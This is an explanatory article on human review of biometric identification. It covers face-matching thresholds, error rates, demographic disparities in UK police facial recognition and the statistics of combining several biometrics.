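# Human Oversight of Biometric Identification: Thresholds, Combined Biometrics, Operator Training and the Errors Reviewers Catch

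## How does a biometric system identify someone, and what does the human reviewer do?

Biometric identification uses a bodily feature, usually the face, fingerprints or iris, to work out who a person is. A computer compares a sample from an unknown person with a database of samples from known people and proposes one or more possible matches. Police forces use it to identify people on CCTV and to find wanted people in a crowd. Border agencies use it to identify travellers, and some shops, casinos and stadiums use it to watch for particular customers.

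The computer's proposed match can be wrong, so organisations usually have a person compare the two images and decide whether they show the same individual before anyone acts on the match. In British policing, officers and trained operators always decide whether and how to use a suggested match, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). How much protection this review gives depends on what the system provides to the reviewer and what else the reviewer can find out.

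### One search, step by step

Suppose a shop camera films a burglar. An officer picks a clear frame from the video and loads it into the system as the probe, the image of the unknown person. Software finds the face and turns it into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. Each algorithm has its own kind of template, so a police force that changes its software has to make new templates from the original photographs.

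The software searches a database called the gallery, which holds templates of known people. According to the Home Office *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search algorithm, the gallery for a national search by British police is about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. In the simplest design, the software compares the probe with every gallery entry in turn and gives each pair a similarity score, which is higher when the two faces are more alike.

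A similarity score is not a probability, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, which tests face recognition algorithms. Developers choose their own scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or, in one case, 300 to 10,000. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the two photographs show the same person. It means very little until someone has measured how often two different people score that high. Some algorithms also adjust each score based on the other photographs in the database, so the same pair can score differently in another database.

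The software then sorts the scores. It may return a ranked list of the most similar entries, called a candidate list, or only the entries that reach a set score, called the threshold. A person then reviews the results. The review may lead to further inquiry, a stop in the street, an arrest, or no action.

### Verification, identification, live and retrospective use

In verification, or one-to-one comparison, a biometric system checks whether someone is the person they claim to be. When a pharmacist logs in to a drug cabinet as a particular employee, for example, the system compares the pharmacist's face only with that employee's photograph. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the system searches a whole gallery. It is harder because when the person is not in the gallery, the algorithm has to give every entry a low score.

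Face recognition at an aircraft gate can involve a search, even though it looks like verification. In a US pilot that began in 2018, software compared a photograph of each passenger with a gallery of the people expected on that flight. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) distinguish searches like this, where the person should be in the gallery, from those where the person probably isn't, such as a casino's check for compulsive gamblers. The reviewer faces different errors in each case. At the gate, the usual error is a miss, which airline staff can correct by checking the passenger's face and papers. At a stadium that checks tens of thousands of visitors against a short list of banned people, almost nobody is on the list, so false matches fall on bystanders.

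Police searches also differ in timing. In retrospective facial recognition, the image comes from a past event, as with the burglar. In live facial recognition, the system compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a gallery called a watchlist, and raises an alert when a face reaches the threshold. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that in 2024 police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces live and used retrospective search 252,798 times. A few forces also have a phone app that officers use to photograph someone they have already stopped, who stays in front of them during the search.

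### How to count the system's errors

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of individual comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold. If software compares 100,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing two different people, and one pair reaches the threshold, the FMR is 1 in 100,000.

Two separate rates measure the accuracy of whole searches, and the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for live use in England and Wales, gives an example of each. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a match. If 1,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk past and the system raises an alert for one of them, the FPIR is 0.1%. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. If ten people on the watchlist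 walk past and the system correctly raises an alert for nine, the TPIR is 90%.

A very low FMR can still produce a high FPIR, because one search makes many comparisons. NIST gives the example of a hypothetical gallery with 20,000 women and an FMR between women of 1 in 100,000. A woman who is not in the gallery has 20,000 chances of a false match, so her FPIR is roughly 20,000 × 0.00001, or 0.2. The exact formula, 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000, gives about 0.18, so nearly one such search in five returns the wrong woman. The gallery also holds 80,000 men, but their FMR is 1 in 10 million, so their FPIR is only 0.008. Women are therefore falsely matched about 25 times as often as men, even though they make up only a fifth of the gallery.

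The sum also runs backwards. Tests of the live system that the London and South Wales forces use found an FPIR of, at worst, 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images, according to the Home Office factsheet. Divide by the size of the watchlist and the implied FMR is about 1 in 60 million. (All this assumes that the comparisons are independent of each other. For some algorithms they aren't, and the arithmetic then fails.)

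The reviewer faces a rate different from these, the share of alerts that are wrong. At the College of Policing's two rates, if 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist, the system raises nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. London's cameras did far better in 2024–25. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were true, with an FPIR of 0.0003%. But a low FPIR doesn't guarantee that most alerts are right, because that also depends on how many people on the watchlist pass the camera.

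### Searches that can return nothing, and searches that cannot

With a threshold, a search may return no candidates. In an example from NIST, the top three candidates score 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626, and five more score lower. The reviewer would see one face at a threshold of 3.0 and none at 3.2.

Without a threshold, the same search returns all eight candidates, whoever is in the probe. Police investigators have traditionally searched this way. If the person is in the gallery, the right entry is usually among the candidates. If not, everyone on the list is the wrong person, so the FPIR is 1. The scores may be lower in that case, but the reviewer still gets a ranked list of the most similar faces in the database.

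The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports results for the British national search algorithm with and without a threshold, using a gallery of about 180,000 images. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery, or 99.91%. At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm found only 91.9% of them, but none of the 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery returned anyone. The photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many CCTV stills.

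The 99.91% figure covers only searches for people known to be in the gallery, so it is not the chance that the top candidate is the culprit. An investigator with a CCTV image doesn't know whether the burglar has ever been in custody. The laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates, though lists in practice may be shorter. If a list of 200 includes the right person, with one photograph on file, the reviewer should reject the other 199 faces.

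### Who reviews the result

In a retrospective search, the first reviewer is the operator. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document*, which governs such searches in London, says operators receive the candidates in ranked order with similarity scores, and tells them not to assume that a high rank means a match. An operator who accepts a candidate writes a match report. The report lists the features that look alike, such as the nose, hairline, ears or scars, and confirms that the operator has considered image quality, lighting and the time between the two photographs. At this stage the operator has little information besides the pictures. The operator doesn't have to decide before someone walks away, but the work can still be fast. The Home Office factsheet mentions an identification within ten minutes after an assault in a woman's home.

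The London policy handles doubt unevenly. An operator who is inclined to reject a match because of, say, poor lighting should first consider asking a colleague, whereas one who is inclined to accept it writes the report and passes it on.

The match goes to the investigator, with a warning that it is "NOT an expert facial comparison" and that the investigator must follow all viable lines of enquiry. Investigators can look beyond the face by checking police records, comparing the match with the other evidence in the case and making local inquiries. They also generally have more time; even in the quick successes the factsheet describes, the arrest came within 24 or 48 hours. But the policy lets a constable consider whether the match gives reasonable grounds for suspicion, so an arrest can come before most of these checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial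 Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence.

Live alerts go to an operator at the screen and an engagement officer in the street. The operator compares the camera image with the watchlist image and advises the engagement officer, who decides whether to approach. Both are supposed to allow for conditions that cause software errors, such as glare, dim light, a head covering or a face turned down, and they have to decide before the person is out of reach. The engagement officer can also look at the actual person and, after stopping them, ask who they are. This is a much better check than looking at the photograph again, but by then an innocent passer-by has been through a police stop.

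At British ports, the review has more steps. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), a police officer reviews the alert first and refers an apparent match to an immigration officer, who reviews it again. If both officers think it is a match, the immigration officer sends a description of the traveller to a colleague, who approaches the traveller and establishes their identity, nationality and legal status. The procedure doesn't specify a time for any of these steps.

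The people who decide whether to make an arrest have less training in comparing faces than facial examiners, who specialize in detailed forensic comparison. The examiners may not see the images until much later. In London, facial comparison to the standard of evidence is available after a suspect has been charged.

### The two errors a reviewer can make

A reviewer can accept a false match or reject a true one. What a reviewer cannot do is recover somebody whom the system failed to return. Review therefore only ever removes matches, and the question is which ones. Suppose the system's TPIR is 90% and reviewers accept 90% of the true matches they see. Together they find 81% of the people they are looking for. If the FPIR is 1 in 1,000 and reviewers wrongly accept one false match in ten, the combined rate falls to 1 in 10,000. (The reviewers' figures here are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

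Counting only one type of error makes bad reviewers look good. In the earlier example, the camera produced nine true alerts and 100 false ones. An officer who dismisses every alert without looking never stops an innocent person and is right on 100 of 109 alerts, or 92%, but finds none of the nine people correctly flagged. An officer who accepts every alert finds all nine but wrongly stops 100 other people.

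The errors also harm different people. A false match in a retrospective search implicates someone in the gallery, which in Britain mostly means someone police have detained before. In live use, it can implicate anyone who walks past the camera. Rejecting a true match may let a wanted person go, but it may also leave a missing person unfound, because watchlists include both. Live facial recognition helped South Wales Police find a 14-year-old girl at risk of sexual exploitation, whom they would have missed if an officer had rejected the match.

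Rejected true matches are also much harder to count. An officer who stops the wrong person will often discover the mistake on establishing who the person is, but when an operator dismisses a correct alert, the person walks on and nobody learns of it. The College of Policing defines a false alert as one that the operator has judged to be false, so the reviewer's mistake is recorded as a system error. One remedy is to send people whose identity is known past the camera. Police forces can do this with a "Blue Watchlist" of their own staff, whom they mix into the crowd to measure the system's TPIR. The same test could measure the reviewers' accuracy if someone recorded their decision on each alert, and the Home Office already expects its live operators to keep such a log.

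## What does a confidence threshold achieve?

A confidence threshold determines which matches a reviewer sees. Raising it removes false matches before anyone has to judge them, but it also removes some true ones. In 2024 British police chiefs raised the threshold on their national database because the system was wrongly matching women, Black people and younger people too often. They reversed the change a month later because forces were getting too few results. Judging that decision requires knowing how many true matches the higher threshold removes and whom the lower threshold harms.

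### Same-person and different-person scores

Suppose an algorithm scores thousands of pairs of photographs, some showing the same person twice and others showing two different people. Most same-person pairs get high scores and most different-person pairs get low ones. But some people look alike, and bad light or a turned head can make two photographs of the same person look different. The two sets of scores therefore usually overlap, and a threshold inside the overlap accepts some false matches and rejects some true ones. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but rejects more true ones.

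The National Physical Laboratory has tested four algorithms for British police on the same 401 people, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The probes for the still-image tests included custody-style photographs, smartphone pictures, ordinary camera shots and selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each of six groups, Asian, Black and white women and men. The laboratory ran searches both with and without the person's own photograph in the gallery.

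*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the earliest of these tests, on NEC's NeoFace algorithm, which the London and South Wales police forces use. In searches with smartphone pictures, the highest score between two different people was 0.653, leaving aside a pair of identical twins. Five pictures scored lower than that against the right person, between 0.55 and 0.64. In four of them, reflections in the person's glasses obscured the face and eyes, and in the fifth, the sun cast dark shadows over the eye sockets. A threshold of 0.66 would have excluded every false match but also lost those five true ones. An officer could take another picture if the person were still present, an option that an investigator working from a CCTV image doesn't have.

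The twins are a harder case. In the later tests of two other algorithms, their scores against each other fell within the usual range for two photographs of one person. Neither was mistaken for the other while both were in the gallery, because each twin's own photograph scored higher. If only one twin has a police record, though, a threshold won't stop the system from wrongly matching the other twin's photograph to that record.

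Changing the threshold rarely changes the two error rates by the same amount. With FaceVACS, the Cognitec algorithm that police use for national searches, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the TPIR from 91.9% to 99.0% and the FPIR from zero to 2.7%. Lowering it again to 0.70 raised the TPIR only to 99.8%, but produced a false match in 32.6% of searches for people who weren't in the gallery.

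Raising the threshold makes a system miss more of the people it should identify, and how many more depends on how well the biometric separates people. In iris results that NIST updated in May 2026, for a database of 500,000 people, cutting the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from 1% to 0.1% raised the share of people an algorithm missed from 1.2% to 11.3% when it searched with one eye. With both eyes, the same cut raised the share only from 0.51% to 0.61%.

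### Why 0.9 does not mean 90%

Each developer chooses its own scale, so a threshold can be interpreted only if the algorithm is known. At a threshold of 0.70, Cognitec produced false matches in nearly a third of the relevant searches. NeoFace, tested with photographs of the same people and a gallery of nearly the same size, produced no score as high as 0.66 in 3,943 such searches. For the French company Idemia's algorithm, a sensible threshold on these photographs is about 3,500. Some police deployments of Corsight's live system have used a threshold of 55. If a force changed its software but kept the old number, its new threshold would be more or less arbitrary.

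Scores wouldn't be probabilities even on a scale from 0% to 100%. The chance that a match is right depends on how likely the person was to be in the gallery, which the algorithm can't determine from the two photographs.

Suppose Cognitec runs 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80, with the error rates from the laboratory's test. If 500 of the probes show people in the gallery, the system returns the right person in 495 searches and only wrong people in about 14, so about 97% of the searches with a result have found the right person. If only ten of the probes show people in the gallery, the system finds the right person in about ten searches and returns only wrong people in about 27, so that share falls to 27%. An officer who reads a high score as near-certainty would be roughly right in the first case and badly wrong in the second, even though the software and the threshold are the same.

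### Why a bigger gallery needs a stricter threshold

The sum for the gallery with 20,000 women works for a gallery of any size, N, if the comparisons are independent of each other:

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

An FMR of one in a million gives an FPIR of about 1% with a watchlist of 10,000 images. With the 19 million custody images on the national database, a search for someone not in the gallery would almost certainly produce a false match, and would return 19 wrong images on average. To bring the FPIR back to 1% at that size, the FMR would have to be about one in 1.9 billion.

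Real comparisons aren't fully independent. The laboratory's 180,000 gallery photographs show only about 116,000 people, so anyone who resembles a person with five photographs on file is likely to match several of them. Some people also seem more likely than others to be falsely matched. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), volunteers walked past the cameras about ten times each, and at a threshold of 55, all seven false alerts came from three people. When false matches cluster, fewer searches produce one than the formula predicts, but the same few people may be stopped repeatedly.

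At low error rates, the formula implies that false alerts are proportional to the size of the watchlist, so a list a tenth of the size produces a tenth of the false alerts. The laboratory applied this rule to Corsight. It measured an FPIR of 0.17% at threshold 55 with 180,000 images, and from that it expected an FPIR of about 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 and 1 in 57,000 for one of 1,800. The TPIR barely depends on the size of the list, so shortening a watchlist reduces false alerts with almost no loss of true alerts for the people who stay on it.

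The same arithmetic gives a higher FPIR for national searches, because the real gallery is about 105 times as large as the one in the Cognitec test. If the comparisons were independent, the FPIR of 0.2% that the laboratory measured at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 19%, and the 2.7% at 0.80 would become about 94%. At 0.90, the test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,300, which would become nearly 8% on the full database. These figures are rough, since the national gallery has a different mix of people and poor CCTV stills can shift both sets of scores, but a threshold that produced no false matches in the test could still produce them on the full database.

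### When almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist

In the same crowd of 100,000, with ten people on the watchlist and a TPIR of 90%, making the FPIR ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, reduces the number of false alerts to about ten. The system still raises nine true alerts, so slightly more than half of the alerts the operator sees are still false.

In the Corsight test, making the threshold stricter, from 50 to 60, cut the FPIR roughly tenfold, from 0.52% to 0.05%, and lowered the TPIR from 91.7% to 86.7%. A similar change in the crowd example would bring the FPIR to 1 in 100,000 and the TPIR to about 85%. The system would then produce 8.5 true alerts and one false one on average, so roughly nine alerts in ten would be right. It would also miss one extra wanted person for every two crowds of this size, which most police forces would presumably accept.

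But on a street where only one person in the 100,000 is on the watchlist, the stricter system raises an average of 0.85 true alerts for each false one, so most alerts are wrong again. A low FPIR also doesn't increase the number of wanted people who walk past. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that police who tried live recognition on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces and had a single false match, but made no arrests directly from the technology.

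A stricter threshold also leaves the reviewer with harder cases. The false matches that pass it have the highest scores, and reviewers do worse on those.

### Which people the system falsely matches

An algorithm may give higher scores to pairs of different people in some groups than in others. A single threshold then produces a different false match rate for each group. The Cognitec results show how large the difference can be. In this table, the TPIR covers all the volunteers, and the other columns give the FPIR for searches with probes from each group.

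| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about a hundred times the 0.1% rate for white women. The ratio fell to about five to one at 0.70, but at that threshold most searches for Black women who weren't in the gallery returned somebody. Skin colour alone doesn't explain the pattern. At 0.80, the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 5.3% for Asian men. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

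At a threshold of 0.90, the false matches disappeared, but a gap appeared between racial groups in how often the system missed people. It found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the gallery, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. A missed match rarely harms a suspect, but it can harm the victim of the crime or a missing person.

The person whom a retrospective search falsely matches usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe, so the mix of probes matters as well. The laboratory recalculated its results for probes with the same mix as police arrests, of which about 69% were of white men and 7% of Asian men. With no threshold, 47% of the top-ranked false candidates were white men and 19% were Asian men. With a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 29% and 27%. So the threshold increased the imbalance, even though it reduced the number of false matches for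 every group. (The test gallery held equal numbers from each group. In a real gallery the shares would be different.)

For the live tests, the 401 people walked past police cameras among real crowds in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, wearing barcoded badges that logged each pass. The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of about 180,000. At a threshold of 0.64, NeoFace recognised the volunteers on 79% of their walks and never falsely matched them. At 0.60, the default, it recognised them on 85% of their walks, with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.25%. At 0.58, the figures were 88% and 0.48%.

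The results also depended on another setting and on crowding. When the laboratory loosened the rules for which faces the software would try to match, the TPIR at 0.60 rose to 89% and the FPIR to 0.30%. On the busiest day, the system recognised people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of their walks and taller people on 91%, probably because others blocked the camera's view, a problem that lowering the threshold can't fix.

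Six people had false matches at a threshold of 0.60 under the original settings. Four were Black, two were Asian and none was white, although white people made up 45% of the walks. Mansfield found that this imbalance was not statistically significant, but with six people only an extreme imbalance would be significant. Eleven Black people and four Asian people had false matches at 0.58, and again no white people did. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where operations allow it.

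Corsight's live system showed a similar pattern on the same video. At a threshold of 50, the FPIR was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory judged this setting not equitable for a watchlist of 18,000, because the expected rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375, well above the 1 in 1,000 limit that College of Policing guidance suggests. It judged the same setting equitable for a watchlist of 1,800, because the rate would fall to about 1 in 3,700, although Black women would still account for a disproportionate share of the false alerts. The laboratory's "equitable" can mean that a disparity is too small to matter in practice, or that the test had too few errors to establish one. At 55, the threshold that some deployments have used, the laboratory found no significant difference, but the test produced only seven false alerts.

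Idemia's algorithm did best. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), scores for the right person ran from 3,981 to 18,922, while the top scores in searches for people not in the gallery ran from 1,077 to 3,051. Because these ranges didn't overlap, any threshold in the gap gave a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 100% and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of zero for every group. Disparities returned when the laboratory deliberately chose a bad threshold of 2,010. The FPIR was then 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though only the differences by age were statistically significant. The algorithm still treated groups differently, but on these photographs the differences were too small to push anyone across a threshold in the gap.

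### What the best algorithms can do now

NIST's much larger tests gave similar results. Its 2019 study of demographic effects found that error rates differed between groups much more for false matches than for misses, across many but not all algorithms (NIST, 2019). In searches of 1.6 million US mugshots, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, according to a NIST (2019) news release. A better algorithm may therefore reduce both false matches and misses, whereas raising the threshold on a poor one reduces false matches but increases misses.

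The leading algorithms have improved much since then. In 2023, Idemia's algorithm correctly matched 99.88% of faces in NIST's 12-million mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in every type of mugshot search in NIST's latest results, including the one with 12 million people. Its rivals are close, and Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between developers are narrowing and that they now compete on harder tasks, such as matching faces in profile.

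Differences between demographic groups persisted in NIST's September 2026 results for one-to-one comparison, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). The best figures come from good photographs. The error rate in NIST's tests is about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, but accuracy is much lower on surveillance images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

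In slides from 2026, Grother of NIST charts the progress of one American developer, Rank One Computing, from 2017 to 2026. The chart shows how often each new version of its software fails to match two photographs of the same person, with the false match rate (FMR) held at one in a million. An organisation gets none of these gains until it replaces its software, and Grother lists the continued use of a legacy algorithm as a risk.

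### The Police National Database raises its threshold, then lowers it

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database. The Home Office updated the search algorithm in 2021 and, after tests the next year, reported seven times as many correct matches as before. The tests also showed more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups.

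In September 2024 police chiefs learned that a National Physical Laboratory review, commissioned by the Home Office, had found the system more likely to suggest wrong matches when the probe showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. According to internal documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered an increase in the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The Home Office published the laboratory's findings in December 2025.

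At the current rate of searching, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches a month return a result. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias but also caused a serious loss of operational effectiveness. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Their complaint is supported by the fact that a candidate is only a lead, which a trained operator and an investigator are both supposed to check before anyone acts, but they can't check a suspect the search never returns. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

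Critics doubt that this justifies the lower threshold. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London force's use of facial recognition, told the reporters that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that wrong matches also waste police time. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, pointed to the delay and said that meaningful oversight requires research to be published promptly. The absence of reported wrongful arrests offers limited reassurance, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match.

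How much the forces lost depends on how many of the missing results showed the right person. If real probes behaved like the laboratory's photographs and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, Cognitec would have kept about 92% of its true matches. Since only 14% of searches still returned anyone, at most about 15% of all searches could then have involved a person in the gallery. Most of the results that disappeared would have been false matches, and the forces would have lost very little. But real probes are often poor CCTV stills, on which the right person may score well below 0.90, so the forces may have lost many true matches. They could test this by checking how many of the searches that led to a confirmed identification would have returned nothing at the higher threshold.

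The forces rely on human review, but review can reduce errors without reducing bias. If reviewers wrongly accept one false match in ten, whatever the person's race or sex, review cuts errors by 90% but leaves the ratio between groups unchanged. To remove the bias, reviewers would have to be better at rejecting false matches of Black women than of white women. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results provide no evidence that reviewers are. The Home Office nonetheless relied on review in its response to the findings, and the police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of the manual checks.

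The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters what threshold police now use. The *Summary* gives a TPIR of over 99% at the operational setting, and in the laboratory's results Cognitec reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below. This suggests that police use a threshold in that range, which is where the large differences between groups appear. The *Summary* describes these differences as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but if this inference is right, those circumstances include the setting that police use every day.

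The replacement appears to be the Idemia algorithm, which the laboratory tested for the Home Office's new facial matching service. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm, would test it in operation early in 2026 and would then evaluate it. It expected the algorithm to enter service during 2026, but it is unclear whether national searches have switched to it. Police will have to choose a threshold for it too. The test that found the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 used good photographs and a gallery about a hundredth the size of the national one. The highest scores for wrong matches will rise in a gallery of 19 million images, and blurred CCTV stills will lower the scores for correct matches. The Home Office would therefore need to repeat the test with both before it could rely on a threshold of 3,500.

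## What does combining several biometrics achieve?

Raising the threshold on a face search removes false matches but also some true ones. Adding a second biometric can reduce both false matches and missed matches, because two people with similar faces rarely have similar fingerprints. India's national identity system relies on combined biometrics to check new applicants against more than a billion records. But some ways of combining biometrics make the results worse. A police investigator also often has nothing to combine, because a CCTV image shows a face but no fingerprints.

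### Features, scores, ranks and decisions

Fusion combines the evidence from several kinds of biometric, called modalities. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (2019) classifies fusion methods by the stage at which they combine it. Feature-level fusion joins the templates into one before comparing anything. Score-level fusion compares each modality separately and then combines the similarity scores, for instance by taking the average or the highest. Rank-level fusion combines candidate lists, so someone who is second on the face list and first on the fingerprint list has an average rank of 1.5 and may be first on the combined list. Decision-level fusion takes only a match or no match from each modality and applies a rule such as a majority vote.

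Less information remains at each later stage. A decision doesn't show by how much a score passed the threshold, and a rank doesn't show whether even the top candidate looks much like the probe. Rank fusion alone therefore can't establish that someone is missing from the gallery. Scores keep most of the useful information and are easy to combine, and *An Integrated Soft Computing Approach to a Multi-biometric Security Model* (2018) describes them as the preferred choice where they are available. Some commercial systems provide only their decisions, so buyers can use only decision-level fusion.

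### Requiring both matches, or accepting either

Suppose a face system has a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 and misses 2% of true matches, while a fingerprint system has an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and misses 1%. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

If the rule requires both biometrics to match, a false match occurs only when two different people pass both tests by chance. The FMR is 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million. But the right person can now fail either test, so the combined system misses 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%, of genuine matches.

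If either match is enough, the system misses the right person only when both tests do, which happens in 0.02% of cases (0.02 × 0.01). The false match rate (FMR) is about 1.1 in 1,000 (1 − 0.999 × 0.9999), slightly worse than for the face alone.

In a large search, requiring both systems to match is much more useful than accepting a match from either. With a gallery of 10,000 people, the face system would return a false match for almost everyone who isn't in the gallery, and the fingerprint system for 63% of them. Requiring both lowers this false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 0.1%. Accepting either suits a phone or a door better, because the system compares the user with only one person and the more common problem is locking out the owner.

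### Why likelihood ratios do better

Both rules waste information. Suppose a face score falls just below its threshold but the fingerprints are almost identical. A rule that requires both biometrics to match rejects the pair, even though two different people would almost never produce such similar fingerprints.

A likelihood ratio makes use of the near miss. For each modality, it divides how often a score occurs when the samples come from one person by how often it occurs when they come from two:

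LR(score) = p(score | same person) / p(score | different people)

If the modalities are independent, the software multiplies their ratios and accepts the match when the product exceeds a threshold. In the example, to use invented figures, the face score might be 5 times as common for the same person as for different people, and the fingerprint score 100,000 times as common, which gives a product of 500,000. In another pair, both scores might barely pass their separate thresholds, with ratios of 40 and 100 and a product of 4,000. At a threshold of 100,000, the software accepts the first pair and rejects the second. The rule that requires both matches rejects the first pair, because its face score is too low, and accepts the second.

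The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, shows that no other rule misses fewer true matches at a given FMR if the ratios are correct. Developers have to estimate the ratios from sample pairs, and the estimates are weakest for high scores between different people, because these are rare. Like a similarity score, a ratio isn't the probability of a match. If each of 10,000 people in a gallery was equally likely beforehand to be the right one, a ratio of 500,000 gives odds of only about 50 to 1 that the match is correct.

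### When a second biometric makes the result worse

John Daugman, a Cambridge computer scientist who developed algorithms for iris recognition, argued in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* that a strong biometric can be better alone than combined with a weaker one. He had already examined combined tests in *Biometric Decision Landscapes* (2000). *Combining Multiple Biometrics* uses the example of a weak test that wrongly accepts 1 in 100 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 genuine users, and a strong test for which both rates are 1 in 1,000. Over 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors.

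Accepting a person who matches on either test produces 1,099 false acceptances and one false rejection. Requiring a match on both produces one false acceptance and 1,099 false rejections. Each rule produces 1,100 errors in total, 5.5 times as many as the strong test alone. Under each rule, one error rate is lower than the strong test's, but the other is higher than the weak test's.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on leaving the weak test's threshold unchanged. Suppose the operator loosens the weak test until it rejects only 1 genuine user in 2,000 but accepts 1 impostor in 10. Requiring both matches now gives about 150 false rejections and 10 false acceptances, or 160 errors in total, which is fewer than the strong test makes alone. Security specialist Dan Geer (2005), in *Read two biometrics, get worse results*, compared this to medical screening, where everyone first takes a cheap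 test that misses almost nobody, and those who test positive then take a more precise one.

Daugman's total also gives equal weight to impostors and genuine users, which suits controlling entry at a door but not searching a database. In a search of a million records, nearly every comparison is between two different people. The strong test alone would return about 1,000 false matches, and the two tests together would return about 10. Missed matches would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%, an increase many agencies would accept.

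The argument also does not apply to well-designed score fusion. A weak test usually produces likelihood ratios close to 1, which barely change the product, so with correct ratios the combination does at least as well as the strong test alone. Two equally strong tests can also work better together than alone, under either rule, if the operator adjusts their thresholds. Daugman gives the example of two irises, and NIST's iris results support this.

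### Shared errors, poor samples and people who cannot enrol

In practice, errors in different biometrics often have a common cause. If half of the missed fingerprints in the face and fingerprint example came from careless operators who also spoiled the face photograph, accepting either match would miss at least 0.5% of people, 25 times the calculated 0.02%.

Two samples of the same biometric are especially likely to fail together. According to *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a person's fingerprints tend to be similar in quality, and conditions such as cataracts affect both eyes. A different modality is more likely to add new information. For example, no face-matching threshold could reliably separate identical twins, but they have different fingerprints and irises.

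A poor sample should count for less, because a blurred photograph gives a low score even for the right person. Aadhaar, India's national identity system, can therefore weight each biometric by the quality of its sample. The EU's Entry/Exit System registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU. Under *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019), it stores poor-quality fingerprints but excludes them entirely from identification searches at the border. This avoids some false matches, but presumably makes it easier for a traveller with worn fingerprints to register twice.

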